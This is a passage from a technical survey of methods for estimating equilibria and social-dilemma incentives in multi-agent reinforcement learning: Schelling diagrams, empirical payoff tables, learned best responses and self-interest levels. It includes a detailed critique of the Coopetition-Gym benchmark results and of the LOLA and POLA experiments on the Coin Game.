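These results don't contradict Melting Pot's finding about prosocial agents. Guo and colleagues measured returns among agents that had trained together, whereas Melting Pot tested agents with partners they hadn't trained with.

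Guo and colleagues also measured behaviour directly, for example by counting the apples left on the map in the harvesting games. A high count usually indicates restraint. But very altruistic agents sometimes left so many apples for others that the group's return fell, and agents that never picked an apple would also get a high count. Such measures can help explain a return but can't replace it.

### Conclusions that don't require an equilibrium

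If the bots and scenarios are fixed, an evaluator can rank agents by their returns without knowing any equilibrium. The ranking depends on the choice of bots and the weight given to each scenario. Suppose one agent scores 1.8 on one substrate and 0.4 on three others, while a second scores 0.7 on all four. With equal weights, the first has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.70, although the second does better on three substrates.

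Held-out partners can also show whether an agent's skills generalise, but a lower return with strangers does not by itself show that they don't. In the resident test above, the three agents that contribute 50 earn much less than they would among themselves, but they have not failed to adapt, because no other common level of effort would have earned them more. Comparing different agents in the same scenario is therefore more informative than comparing one agent's returns before and after its partners change.

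Researchers can also run ablations, in which they change one part of an algorithm or environment and measure the effect. In an extension of SMACv2, the first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range, but each of the others can see it only with probability p. The designers removed the list of available actions because p made little difference when it was included. Without the list, teams came close to winning consistently in some cases when p was 1, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when p was 0. Only the visibility of enemies differed, so hiding them must have caused the drop. Hiding enemies may also lower the best achievable win rate, so it is unknown how much of the drop better algorithms could recover.

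## Estimating the incentives of an environment that cannot be solved

In a solved game, a derivation shows whether the agents face a conflict of interest and how much one of them could gain by changing its policy. In larger environments such as grid worlds, rankings and ablations don't show either, so researchers estimate both by simulation. They reduce the game to a choice among a few complete policies, train a new agent to look for profitable deviations, or change the rewards and see when selfish learners start to act in the group's interest.

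### Schelling diagrams

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots what a player earns from each of two policies against the number of other players who cooperate. To make one, an evaluator picks a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, runs many episodes with every possible mixture of the two, and averages the cooperators' and defectors' returns separately for each mixture.

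The table gives the points of such a diagram for the team-production game. Contributing 50 counts as cooperating, and contributing nothing counts as defecting.

| Other players who contribute 50 | Payoff from contributing 50 | Payoff from contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 107.0 | 96.6 |
| 2 | 158.5 | 157.0 |
| 3 | 205.0 | 208.5 |

A player gains by defecting only if the other three all contribute. If these were the only two policies, any outcome with three contributors and one free rider would be an equilibrium.

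The evaluator has to compare payoffs that the same player could get. In a group with three contributors, the free rider earns 208.5 and each contributor earns 158.5. If one contributor defected, only two would remain, and the new defector would earn 157.0, which is 1.5 less than before. The difference of 50 between the free rider and a contributor is therefore not what a contributor would gain by defecting.

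*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used Schelling diagrams to check that the four grid worlds in which it tested a new algorithm were social dilemmas. It applied a many-player version of the fear-and-greed test described earlier. Fear means that defecting yields a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does so when most others cooperate. The paper found fear in a stag-hunting game, greed in a version of Clean Up and a snow-clearing game, and both in a coin-collecting game. By the same test, the team-production game has greed but not fear.

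The rules of the snow-clearing game explain its result. Clearing a snowdrift gives each of the four players 6 and takes 4 from the player who clears it. If the other three defect, a player still gains 2 by clearing a drift, so fear is not an incentive to defect. But the player would gain 6 if somebody else cleared it.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) drew Schelling diagrams for an apple-harvesting game. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and players can fire a beam that removes another player for 25 steps. Some policies used the beam ("taggers") and others did not. After 3,000 training episodes, taggers earned more than non-taggers however many of each were playing, so the estimated equilibrium was for everyone to tag. The average return was highest with seven non-taggers.

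The group did better with some tagging than with none, because tagged players cannot harvest while they are out of the game, which gives the apples time to recover. Non-taggers are therefore not necessarily cooperators.

The diagram also changed during training. After 500 episodes, each additional non-tagger lowered the returns of both groups. After 3,000 episodes, once there were more than five non-taggers, adding another lowered the returns of non-taggers but raised those of the remaining taggers. Only the policies had changed. A Schelling diagram therefore describes two particular kinds of policy in an environment, and training them further may change the diagram. It also can't show whether some third policy would earn more than both.

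### Tables of payoffs between policies

Empirical game-theoretic analysis extends the same idea to any number of policies. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey more than twenty years of work on it. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a small set of policies, either written by hand or trained.
2. Simulate combinations of these policies many times and record each player's average payoff.
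3. Solve the resulting table as if it were an ordinary matrix game.
4. Look for a policy that does better against the solution, add it to the table and repeat.

The survey illustrates this with three bidders who compete for three items in successive auctions. Each policy bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the value that the next item would add to the bidder's winnings. The payoff table is estimated from 10,000 simulations of each combination of policies. If all three bidders use 0.3, each earns 51.5. A bidder that switches while the other two stay at 0.3 earns 44.2 with 0.5 and 28.9 with 0.7, so all three bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium of the table.

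Since 0.3 is the lowest fraction in the table, the table doesn't show whether bidding even less would earn more. A separate simulation shows that a bidder switching to 0.4 would earn 50.5, so adding that policy would not break the equilibrium. With five bidders, all using 0.3 is no longer an equilibrium, because each earns 37.6 but one that switches to 0.5 earns 39.2.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Seven players with four policies can form 120 combinations if the players are interchangeable, or 16,384 if they have different roles. Checking one candidate requires evaluating far fewer combinations than filling in the table. If all seven interchangeable players use the same policy, the evaluator needs only that combination and the three in which one player switches to another policy.

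Random variation in the simulations can produce false equilibria or hide real ones. If every payoff in the table is within ε of its true value, an estimated deviation gain can be wrong by as much as 2ε, because it is the difference between two payoffs. General statistical bounds on ε are often too loose to help. In a two-bidder example with 20 simulations per combination, the bound was 5.63, but the table's equilibrium had a true deviation gain of 0.01.

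Bootstrapping gave a more useful estimate. Wellman and colleagues randomly resampled the recorded payoffs to build 50 alternative tables, then calculated the original solution's deviation gain in each. The average was 0.24, and 95% of the values were below 0.72. More simulations would narrow this range, but they can't provide any information about policies that the table leaves out.

### How one new policy can remove an equilibrium

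A missing policy can matter even when every payoff in the table is exact. Suppose two players play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, and both know the tenth round is the last. An evaluator starts with two policies. The "retaliator" uses the permanent retaliation described earlier, and the "defector" always defects.

Two retaliators each earn 3 per round, or 30 over the ten rounds. A player that switches to constant defection earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 13. The evaluator would conclude that cooperation between retaliators is an equilibrium, which is true if players can choose only between these two policies.

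The evaluator then adds a "late defector", which behaves like the retaliator but always defects in the tenth round. In each cell, the row player's total comes first.

| | Retaliator | Defector | Late defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliator | 30, 30 | 9, 13 | 27, 31 |
| Defector | 13, 9 | 10, 10 | 13, 9 |
| Late defector | 31, 27 | 9, 13 | 28, 28 |

A player facing a retaliator now does best as a late defector, earning 31 instead of 30, so the cooperative equilibrium disappears. Two late defectors form a new equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching to another policy in the table.

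Adding a policy that starts defecting in the ninth round would remove that equilibrium, because the new policy would earn 29 against a late defector. The evaluator could keep adding policies that defect one round earlier, and each would remove the latest cooperative equilibrium. Only mutual defection would remain an equilibrium after every addition, as the earlier argument about a known last round implies.

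The first table still had some value. No policy can earn more than 31 against a retaliator, so two retaliators are within 1 point of an equilibrium in the full game. Whether a gain of 1 point matters depends on whether the tested agents are likely to find it.

Adding policies can raise the deviation gain of a given outcome but never lower it. The gain calculated from a table is therefore a lower bound on the true gain, apart from sampling error.

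### Training a new agent to find a deviation

Researchers can train the missing policy instead of guessing it. They freeze the policies of all agents except one, replace that agent with a new learner, and train the learner to maximise its own return, which is now a single-agent problem. The deviation gain is at least the new agent's return minus the return of the agent it replaced. It may be larger, because the new agent may not have found the best response.

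In the team-production game, suppose all four agents contribute 50 and a new learner in one position settles on 10. It gains 3.1, about 90% of the 3.5 it would gain from the true best response, which is to contribute nothing. An evaluator can check a learner this way in a solved game before using it in a larger, unsolved one, although the larger game may be harder to learn.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, tested learned best responses in two-player zero-sum games. Their learner combined a neural network with a search over continuations, and had access to the frozen opponent's policy during the search. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, it recovered between 86% and 99.6% of the exact NashConv.

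The learner's results were less consistent in a simplified version of no-limit Texas Hold'em, where it played against simple policies whose exploitability could be calculated. It found 99% of the exploitability of a policy that chose actions at random, compared with 65% for an older method designed for poker. Against a policy that always called, it found only 69%, while the older method found 99%. Each method gives a lower bound on exploitability, so an evaluator can run both and keep the larger figure.

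A failed search is weak evidence that no exploit exists. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of the chess program AlphaZero, then trained a learner to exploit copies saved at different stages. The learner could exploit a copy saved after 50,000 training batches, but not copies saved after 100,000 or more. The researchers suggest that the learner never won against the later copies and so had no successes to learn from. Those copies were not necessarily hard to beat, since their version of AlphaZero could not defeat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5.

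Sometimes an exploit is genuine but has little to do with the skill the evaluator wants to test. In Go, the learner beat a strong version of AlphaZero by taking advantage of how the software scored the final board. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win.

The method also needs a lot of computation. The chess and Go experiments used 68 of Google's specialised AI processors for a day. In Leduc poker, the learned version took 150 seconds, whereas an exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second. There is therefore no reason to use the method where an exact answer is available. In a mixed-motive game with several roles, the evaluator has to train a separate deviator for each role.

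#### An economy with 100 workers and 10 firms

*Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curry, Trott and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to a simulated economy. One hundred workers decide how much to work, which firm to work for and what to buy. Ten firms set wages and prices, and a government sets taxes. When all of them learned independently from the start, the economy often collapsed into a state with almost no work or production. To avoid this, the workers trained first while wages, prices and taxes were fixed. The firms started learning once the workers had adapted to a gradually widening range of wages and prices, and the government started once the workers and firms had adapted to a gradually widening range of taxes.

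After training, Curry and colleagues retrained the workers, the firms and the government separately, each time freezing the other two groups. They measured the extra reward as a percentage of how much the group's reward had improved during the original training. In the worst of ten runs, it was less than 3% for workers, 10% for firms and 1% for the government. Apart from a few anomalies, the gains were below 0.2%, 5% and 0.1%, respectively.

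All workers share one neural network, as do all firms, so the test changes the policy of an entire group at once and does not measure what a single worker or firm could gain. Suppose the four agents in the team-production game share one policy. At the equilibrium, where each contributes 34.2, no agent can gain by deviating alone, but moving the whole group to 50 would raise each agent's payoff by 43.6. Once all four contribute 50, the group cannot gain by changing together, although a single agent could gain 3.5 by contributing nothing. A group's gain is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what one of its members could gain.

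Small gains also don't mean the outcome is good. In a version of the economy without exports, training usually ended with very low wages and little work or production, and these outcomes passed the same test. *Learning Solutions in Large Economic Networks using Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Curry, Trott and colleagues, 2023), a shorter account of the work, concludes that the agents had reached "at least a local, approximate equilibrium". The equilibrium may be only local because retraining may miss a profitable policy that is very different from the current one.

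### How much reward the agents must exchange

One measure of a social dilemma's strength is how much of their rewards the players would have to share to overcome it. Suppose each player keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every player prefers to cooperate. A low level means selfish incentives are strong, because the players have to give away most of their rewards before they prefer to cooperate.

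In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, cooperating costs a player 1 and brings its partner 3. With reward exchange, it changes the player's final reward by

−s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 4s.

This is positive when s is below 0.75, so each player has to give away just over a quarter of its reward.

The team-production game needs even less sharing. The agents already split the output equally, so exchanging rewards does not change anyone's share of it, but each agent now bears only a fraction s of the cost of its own effort. An agent's share of the output from one more unit of effort is 0.89 when everyone contributes 50, and higher when the total is lower. If s is below 0.89, contributing the maximum is therefore best whatever the others do.

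If agents could only contribute 0 or 50, with no intermediate efforts, the dilemma would look slightly milder than it is. Switching from 0 to 50 when the others contribute would raise an agent's share of output by 46.5 and cost it 50s, so the threshold would be 46.5/50, or 0.93.

#### Estimates for three Melting Pot environments

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the level by training agents with different values of s. They first trained selfish agents, starting with one player and gradually adding more, so that the agents learned the environment before playing in a full group. They then lowered s in nine steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each step. The estimate is the largest s at which the group's total return was not significantly worse than at the best value tested. They used five training seeds per environment.

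| Environment | Players | Estimated self-interest level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | Group return of 540 at s = 0.29, but 295 at 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | Group return of 4,613 at s = 0.25, but 4,173 at 0.29 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None | Sharing rewards did not raise the group return |

In the first two environments, agents had to give away around 70% to 75% of their rewards before selfish training reliably served the group. The change in Commons Harvest is clear, but the Clean Up estimate depends on the significance threshold. The return at 0.29 was worse than the best with a p-value of 0.06, which Willis and colleagues counted as significant because they used a threshold of 0.1. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the estimate would have been 0.29 to 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest.

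The SocialJax results described earlier provide a rough check. In a seven-player game with s = 0.25, an agent weights another player's reward half as much as its own. This corresponds to SocialJax's sharing ratio of 0.5, which gave the highest return in its version of Clean Up.

Externality Mushrooms shows why low returns are not enough to identify a social dilemma. Red mushrooms give 1 point to the player who eats them, while green ones give 2 points shared among everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Agents trained without the gradual introduction of other players ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little. They had failed to learn that even a selfish player does better in the long run by eating green ones, because these multiply and other players then eat them too. A Schelling diagram supported this explanation, since players were generally better off choosing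 the more prosocial policy. The group's return was highest with one defector, so the game also failed the requirement that every additional cooperator benefit the group.

A weakness of the method is that nobody knows the joint optimum. Willis and colleagues treat agents as fully cooperative if they do as well as agents trained on the group's total reward. But in Commons Harvest, seven agents trained this way collected less than one agent did alone, so they were far from the best possible outcome. A better learning algorithm could raise that standard and change the estimated level.

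The starting policies matter too. When training began from policies learned alone, agents reached good outcomes even at a value of s slightly above the estimated level. The estimate is deliberately cautious because it requires agents to unlearn selfish behavior.

### What may be claimed from each estimate

| Estimate | A claim it can support | What could change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling diagram | Between these two policies, defecting pays more when a given number of others cooperate | A third policy, or different training of the original two |
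| Payoff table | No player gains by switching to another policy in the table, within sampling error | A profitable policy outside the table |
| Learned best response | The agent could gain at least this much | A stronger learner that finds a larger gain |
| Self-interest level | With this algorithm and starting point, agents matched the best group return found when they kept this share of their rewards | A different algorithm, or a better group outcome |

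A profitable deviation is the strongest result these methods can give. If an evaluator confirms over enough episodes that one agent can earn more by switching policy, the agents are not at an equilibrium of the full environment, no matter how many other policies remain untested. If the search finds no profitable deviation, the evaluator should report which policies it covered and how long any new agent trained, and should not call the outcome an equilibrium without that qualification.

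## Making sure the reference solution belongs to the game the agents played

An evaluator can't use a correct solution if it solves a different game from the one the agents trained on. Two games can share a name and a payoff formula but differ in what the agents are rewarded for, how long an episode lasts or which actions are available. Any of these differences can change the equilibrium.

Pant and Yu's experiments with Coopetition-Gym illustrate most of these problems. They trained 16 learning algorithms on the 20 environments under the three reward settings they call private (an agent's own payoff), integrated (its own payoff plus a weighted share of its partners') and cooperative (the group's average payoff).

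### A ceiling for policies that never change

For the five collective-action environments, Pant and Yu compare learners with an upper reference policy, which they describe as the social optimum. In one of the learners, ISAC, each agent separately learns a randomised policy from its own reward. ISAC earned 0.62% to 1.29% more than the reference in all five environments, and it beat the reference with every seed.

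No policy can beat a true optimum, but the reference return is only the highest that a policy can earn by taking the same action at every step. When one step affects the next, a policy that varies its actions can do better. Suppose a single manager runs the fishery described earlier for just two seasons, with a = 0.9 and no discounting. The best plan is to take 53% of the stock in the first season and all of it in the second. A manager who had to take the same share in both seasons would choose 69% and do worse. ISAC's result therefore shows that it found a better sequence of actions than any constant one, but not how close it came to the true optimum, which could be well above both returns.

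In the team-production game, even this explanation fails if the published payoff formula is complete. In that formula, one step does not affect the next, and the group does best when all four agents contribute 50 at every step. No policy can then beat the best constant policy, so ISAC could not have exceeded it by 1.29%.

The reported reference return of 89,390 is also puzzling. Full effort for 100 steps earns each agent about 20,500, or about 82,000 if the agent also counts its three partners' payoffs in full. If 89,390 is one agent's return, the environment must give rewards that the formula leaves out. If it is the team's total, each agent must give each partner's payoff a weight of only 0.03.

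Pant and Yu add that ISAC settled at 35% to 45% of maximum effort in these environments. Under the formula, agents contributing that much to team production would earn between 105 and 123 per step, little more than half of the 205.0 available at full effort. They would also contribute less than the 34.2 they would at the selfish equilibrium, so it is odd to describe this as cooperation.

Finally, two of Pant and Yu's tables give different reference returns. The returns for the five environments average about 1,260,000 in the first, but the summary table lists 1,295,480. ISAC averages about 1,272,000 in both, so it beats the reference by 1.0% in the first table and falls 1.8% short in the summary table.

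### Rewarding agents for their partners' payoffs

As in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, changing the rewards can remove a social dilemma without changing any payoffs. Suppose each agent in the team-production game gives each partner's payoff a weight d. An extra unit of effort raises all four agents' shares of the output, but only the agent that makes the effort pays for it. The change in that agent's reward is

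(1 + 3d) × 4.375 A^(−0.3) − 1,

where A is again the total effort. If d is above about 0.04, this is positive at every possible total, so full effort is the best choice whatever the others do.

| Reward | Effort of each agent in the equal equilibrium | Is there still a dilemma? |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 34.2 | Yes |
| Own payoff plus 0.02 of each partner's | 41.6 | Yes, but a milder one |
| Own payoff plus 0.5 of each partner's | 50 | No |
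| Average payoff of the group | 50 | No |

Agents that contribute 50 have overcome a dilemma if their reward is their own payoff. With either of the last two rewards, they face no dilemma, because contributing 50 gives them the highest reward.

Pant and Yu interpret ISAC's behaviour in the integrated setting as cooperation where a naive analysis would predict free-riding, but with a weight of 0.5, an analysis of the rewards predicts full effort. Results from the private setting would be better evidence of cooperation, and they report that several algorithms exceeded the Nash level there too. However, in the collective-action games that level depends on the mistaken effort formula described earlier, so exceeding it is weak evidence.

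### What a change of leader says about the algorithms

Pant and Yu divide the algorithms into seven independent learners and nine that use centralised training. In centralised training, the agents can use one another's observations while they learn, but later each agent acts only on its own observations.

The App Store environment has three agents, which represent Apple, a leading developer and a small developer. The table compares the best independent learner's return with that of the best centrally trained algorithm.

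| Reward setting | Lead of the best independent learner |
|---|---|
| Private | +8.1% |
| Integrated | −1.7% |
| Cooperative | −3.5% |

The leading kind of algorithm changed between the private and integrated settings in 11 of the 20 environments. In nine of those 11, it changed in the same direction as in the App Store game.

These results are a good reason not to assume that a ranking obtained with one reward will hold with another. They don't show that either kind of algorithm is better at cooperating or at finding equilibria, because a high return means something different in each setting. In the cooperative setting, all agents have the same reward, so a higher return is better for every agent, but in the private setting, the agents with the highest returns may be further from equilibrium than the rest, like those that contributed 45 in the earlier team-production example.

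The number 11 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if the two kinds of algorithm were equally good and luck decided which one led, the leader would change in about half of the environments. The consistent direction is better evidence, since chance would produce a split at least as uneven as nine to two only about 7% of the time. But the lead in the integrated setting is uncertain. Across the whole reciprocity group, which includes the App Store game, the independent learner trailed by 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.8% behind to 1.5% ahead.

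Changing the reward setting can also change the size of the rewards, which affects how some algorithms learn. Pant and Yu reject reward size as the explanation, arguing that it would produce a steady trend across the three settings, not a change of sign. But a steady trend can cross zero, and the lead in the App Store game does fall steadily.

A better argument for their conclusion is that the results differ most between the cooperative and private reward settings, even though the cooperative reward is an average and so should be about as large as a typical private reward. This isn't decisive, because the three agents may earn very different amounts. A direct test would be to multiply every private reward by a constant and retrain the algorithms. That leaves the equilibria unchanged, so any change in the ranking would come from the size of the rewards.

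### Returns counted in different units

Pant and Yu also measure how much of an algorithm's return comes from its partners' payoffs. They define this "contribution" as

(integrated return − private return) / integrated return.

The first return comes from agents trained and scored with integrated rewards, and the second from agents trained and scored with private rewards. The two returns are therefore in different units, so the measure can be large even if both sets of agents behave identically.

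Suppose four identical agents each earn a payoff of 100 in both settings and give each partner a weight of 0.5. The integrated return is 100 + 3 × 50 = 250, so the contribution is (250 − 100)/250 = 60%. In general, if n identical agents don't change their behaviour, the contribution is

(n − 1)d / (1 + (n − 1)d).

Pant and Yu report a median of 59.7% for the collective-action group, whose games have four to six agents. Given this close match, the median is no evidence that behaviour changed. It doesn't prove that behaviour stayed the same either, because the weights vary between environments.

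The formula could also explain much of the difference between groups. With a weight of 0.5, unchanged behaviour gives a contribution of 33% for two agents and 71% for six. The trust group, where nearly all the games have two agents, has the lowest median, at 24.2%. Pant and Yu report as a separate finding that the contribution grows with the number of agents roughly as 1 − 1/n, but the formula gives exactly this when d = 1, without any learning.

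The contribution can be positive even when performance declines. Suppose agents trained on private rewards earn 161.4 per step in the team-production game, while agents trained with a weight of 0.5 contribute only 20 each and earn 114.3. The second group's integrated return is 285.8, so the contribution is 44%, although their payoffs are 29% lower. With this weight, the contribution turns negative only if payoffs fall by more than 60%.

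An evaluator can avoid the problem by scoring all agents on their own payoffs, whatever reward they were trained with. If integrated training raised effort from 34.2 to 50, payoffs would rise 27%, from 161.4 to 205.0. The contribution measure would show a 69% improvement, mostly because it counts the partners' payoffs.

Some of Pant and Yu's comparisons do show a real change in behaviour. In their negotiation game, the MASAC algorithm had negative returns with three of seven seeds in the private setting, but earned about 24,000 in the integrated setting. Because the game is symmetric, a partner's payoff should be equally negative, and adding a positive share of it cannot make a return positive. The agents must therefore have behaved differently, unless one partner's losses were much larger than the other's.

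### Episodes with a known last step

The team-production environment always lasts 100 steps, and Coopetition-Gym's documentation lists step information among agents' observations. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a known last round would make constant defection the only equilibrium, but the team-production game is different because it has many one-step equilibria.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, players in a long enough finitely repeated game can come close to any average payoff the folk theorem allows in an infinitely repeated one. The main condition is that each player earns more in some one-step equilibria than in others, so the group can reward or punish players in the last steps by choosing between equilibria.

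Applied to the team-production game, a suitable plan has three parts:

- all four agents contribute 50 in each of the first 99 steps;
- if nobody has deviated, they each contribute 34.2 in the last step;
- if somebody deviates, the group switches for the remaining steps to an equilibrium in which the deviator contributes 50 and the others contribute 29 each.

An agent that deviates in step 99 gains 3.5 at once. In the last step it then earns 145.7 instead of 161.4, a loss of about 16, so it ends up worse off overall. It would lose even more by deviating earlier. The threat is credible because no agent can gain by departing from a one-step equilibrium. Full effort for 99 of the 100 steps is therefore part of an equilibrium for any discount factor above about 0.22. An evaluator who knew only the equal equilibrium could easily conclude that agents cooperating in step 90 had made a mistake.

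*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) shows that the main condition can be relaxed. Some players may start with only one possible equilibrium payoff, as long as the group can create threats against them by using its threats against the other players.

The rules can matter as much as the length of the game. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) shows how a deposit scheme can support cooperation in sufficiently long finite games, including those whose one-step game has a single equilibrium. Conversely, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) describes an endless game in which cooperation is impossible. It is a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and x to a lone defector, with a discount factor that gradually falls towards 1/2.

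The patience threshold from the first section, (T − R)/(T − P), helps explain their result. If x = 5, the threshold is 0.6. The discount factor eventually drops below this, after which cooperation fails, and the failure spreads back to the first round as it would from a known last round. If x = 4, the threshold is 0.5, which the discount factor falls toward but never reaches, so cooperation is possible if the decline is slow enough.

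The reference solution for trained agents should reflect whether their policies can depend on the time. An agent that sees neither the step number nor anything else that reveals it cannot save its defection for the last round. Some learning algorithms also treat a time limit as an interruption and estimate the rewards that would have followed, so they learn to play an endless game even though every episode stops. Plotting average effort at each step can reveal this mismatch, because agents that have learned to exploit the ending will change their behaviour just before it.

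Some environments can also end early. According to Coopetition-Gym's documentation, the two-player trust game stops if trust collapses. An agent that defects too often then loses all its later rewards, which gives it an incentive to cooperate that a one-step equilibrium leaves out.

### Discounting, memory and coarse actions

Researchers often train agents to maximise a discounted return but report the plain sum of rewards. Suppose an investment lowers the reward by 1 in the first of 100 steps and raises it by 0.012 in each later step. The gains add up to 1.19, so investing increases the plain sum. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gains are worth only 0.75, so investing reduces the discounted return. An agent that correctly learns not to invest therefore scores below a reference policy that ignores discounting.

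A reference policy may also use information that the learner doesn't have. In the team-production game, permanent retaliation needs only one step of memory, since each agent contributes 50 if everybody did so in the previous step and 34.2 otherwise. The environment shows agents the previous efforts, so they could learn this policy. If they could see neither past efforts nor past payoffs, they could not retaliate, and every equilibrium would be a sequence of one-step equilibria. Even when agents can see past efforts, an agent that randomises its effort would almost never contribute exactly 50, so a usable rule has to tolerate small deviations from 50.

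Coarse action grids change the equilibria too. If agents can choose only multiples of 10, the equal equilibrium disappears, and the total effort in equilibrium is 140, for example from contributions of 40, 40, 30 and 30. If they can choose only 0 or 50, the equilibria are the ones noted earlier, with three contributors and one free rider, and the average payoff is 171.0. Agents playing one of these would score 0.22 on a cooperation index based on the continuous game, even though the equilibrium is selfish.

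In Pant and Yu's comparison of algorithms, three of the centrally trained ones, QMIX, VDN and COMA, choose from a finite set of actions, while ISAC can choose any effort. QMIX or COMA was the best centrally trained algorithm in three of the four groups of environments, so the comparisons with ISAC in those groups mix the effect of centralised training with that of a different action set.

### Conflicting descriptions of the same game

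Pant and Yu's report and the software's documentation sometimes disagree about which game the agents played or what happened.

| Subject | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Output in team production | Depends on the total effort | Depends on the geometric mean of the efforts, with a bonus above a threshold |
| Agents in the Apache software game | 5 in the specification | 6 in the experiments on failed training; 8 to 40 in the documentation |
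| Memory in the two-player reciprocity game | 10 steps in the specification | 5 steps in the documentation |
| Groups in which centralised training leads | Interdependence and collective action | Interdependence and reciprocity |
| Setting that favours independent learners | Integrated, in the summary of the leader changes | Private, in the App Store results and most of the other changes |
| Failed private-reward runs of three algorithms in the Apache game | 4 of 39 in the main experiment | 45 of 45 in a shorter follow-up |

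The first three disagreements would change the equilibria. A geometric mean is zero if any agent contributes nothing, so an agent could no longer benefit from the others' work without contributing. With the team-production payoffs, going from five agents to six lowers the equal equilibrium from 13.0 each to 5.9. In the reciprocity game, agents receive a bonus when a partner's effort is above its recent average. After a small permanent increase in effort, a ten-step average takes longer to catch up than a five-step one, so the total bonus is almost twice as large.

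Pant and Yu attribute the last disagreement to the timing of the first learning update, which came earlier in the follow-up. They conclude there that neither reward sharing nor reward size was the immediate cause of the failures, but elsewhere they leave both possibilities open.

The software's default settings can also differ from those in the experiments. The Samsung–Sony game lasted 40 steps in the study but lasts 100 by default. The partner-selection game had four agents and 100 steps in the study but has six agents and 50 steps by default. A researcher who runs the package with its default settings and compares the results with the published returns may therefore be comparing different games.

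### A checklist for matching the solution to the game

1. Read the number of agents, episode length, action limits and reward weights from the running environment, and save them with the results.
2. Derive the equilibrium from the reward that each agent maximises, including any weight on its partners' payoffs.
3. State which policies the reference is best among, such as constant policies. If a learner exceeds a supposed optimum, look for an error or a restriction on the reference.
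4. Run the reference policy in the environment and compare its return with a hand calculation.
5. Score all agents on their own payoffs, whatever reward they trained on.
6. Find out whether agents can tell when the episode will end and whether the algorithm treats the time limit as a real ending. Then train again with a random ending and compare the results.
7. Use the same discount factor for the reference policy, the training and at least one of the reported scores.
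8. Solve the game again with the exact set of actions available to each learner.
9. Check that the agents can observe everything the reference policy depends on, including past actions.

### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Coin Game

Researchers have been trying for longer to extend opponent-aware learning beyond matrix games. LOLA, which accounts for the partner's next learning step, led to nearly full cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Foerster and colleagues then tested it in the Coin Game, a grid world in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points.

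If a fraction s of the collected coins match their collector's colour, the agents' combined gain per coin is

1 − 2(1 − s) = 2s − 1.

Naive learners took coins of either colour indiscriminately, so the share of coins they took that matched their own colour, s, was 0.5 and their gain was zero. LOLA agents reached an s of about 0.8, which gives 60% of the best possible gain per coin. When LOLA agents had to infer their partner's policy from its actions, s fell to about 0.6, which gives 20% of the best possible gain.

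In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) report that bugs in the original environment make these results irreproducible. One bug made the red agent win every tie. In their corrected version, LOLA agents quickly learned to always defect. But they also used a later variant of LOLA, a different network and shorter episodes, so the bugs may not explain the whole difference.

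In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, LOLA agents always continued to cooperate after a round of mutual cooperation when a table stored each agent's five probabilities of cooperating. When a neural network produced the probabilities, the agents did so only 41% of the time on average, although the game had the same incentives as in Foerster's experiment. Part of LOLA's difficulty in larger games may therefore come from the neural networks rather than the games.

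The cause is that LOLA measures the size of a learning step by how much the policy's parameters change. Two networks can behave identically but have different parameters, and LOLA then updates them differently. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, POLA, penalises changes in behaviour instead. With neural networks, POLA agents cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation. In the corrected Coin Game, they came close to the maximum cooperative reward and defected against a partner that always defected. Each training run took about a day on one graphics processor.

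According to *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), earlier work found that a variant of LOLA achieved little in a simplified Coin Game, even with a fully cooperative reward that removed the conflict of interest. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which extends this line of research to language models, lists three weaknesses of LOLA: it assumes the partner's learning rule is known, relies on noisy estimates of second derivatives, and looks only one learning step ahead. M-FOS, the algorithm introduced in the 2022 paper, avoids these weaknesses by playing many episodes against a learning partner and finding out by trial and error how to influence it.

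### A known matrix inside a map

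## Whether results in small solved games carry over to larger settings

Even when the reference solution is correct for exactly the game the agents played, success in that game may not predict success in larger settings. In a matrix game, agents don't have to navigate a map or discover what their actions do. The most informative tests of whether results carry over keep the payoffs fixed and add such complications gradually.

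### A Stag Hunt on eight versions of a grid

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, studied a gridworld version of the Stag Hunt. Two agents move on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Both earn 25 if they occupy the stag's square together. An agent earns 2 by reaching a plant and loses 1 by reaching the stag alone. The episode ends once both agents have received a reward, so each in effect makes a single choice, as in a matrix game.

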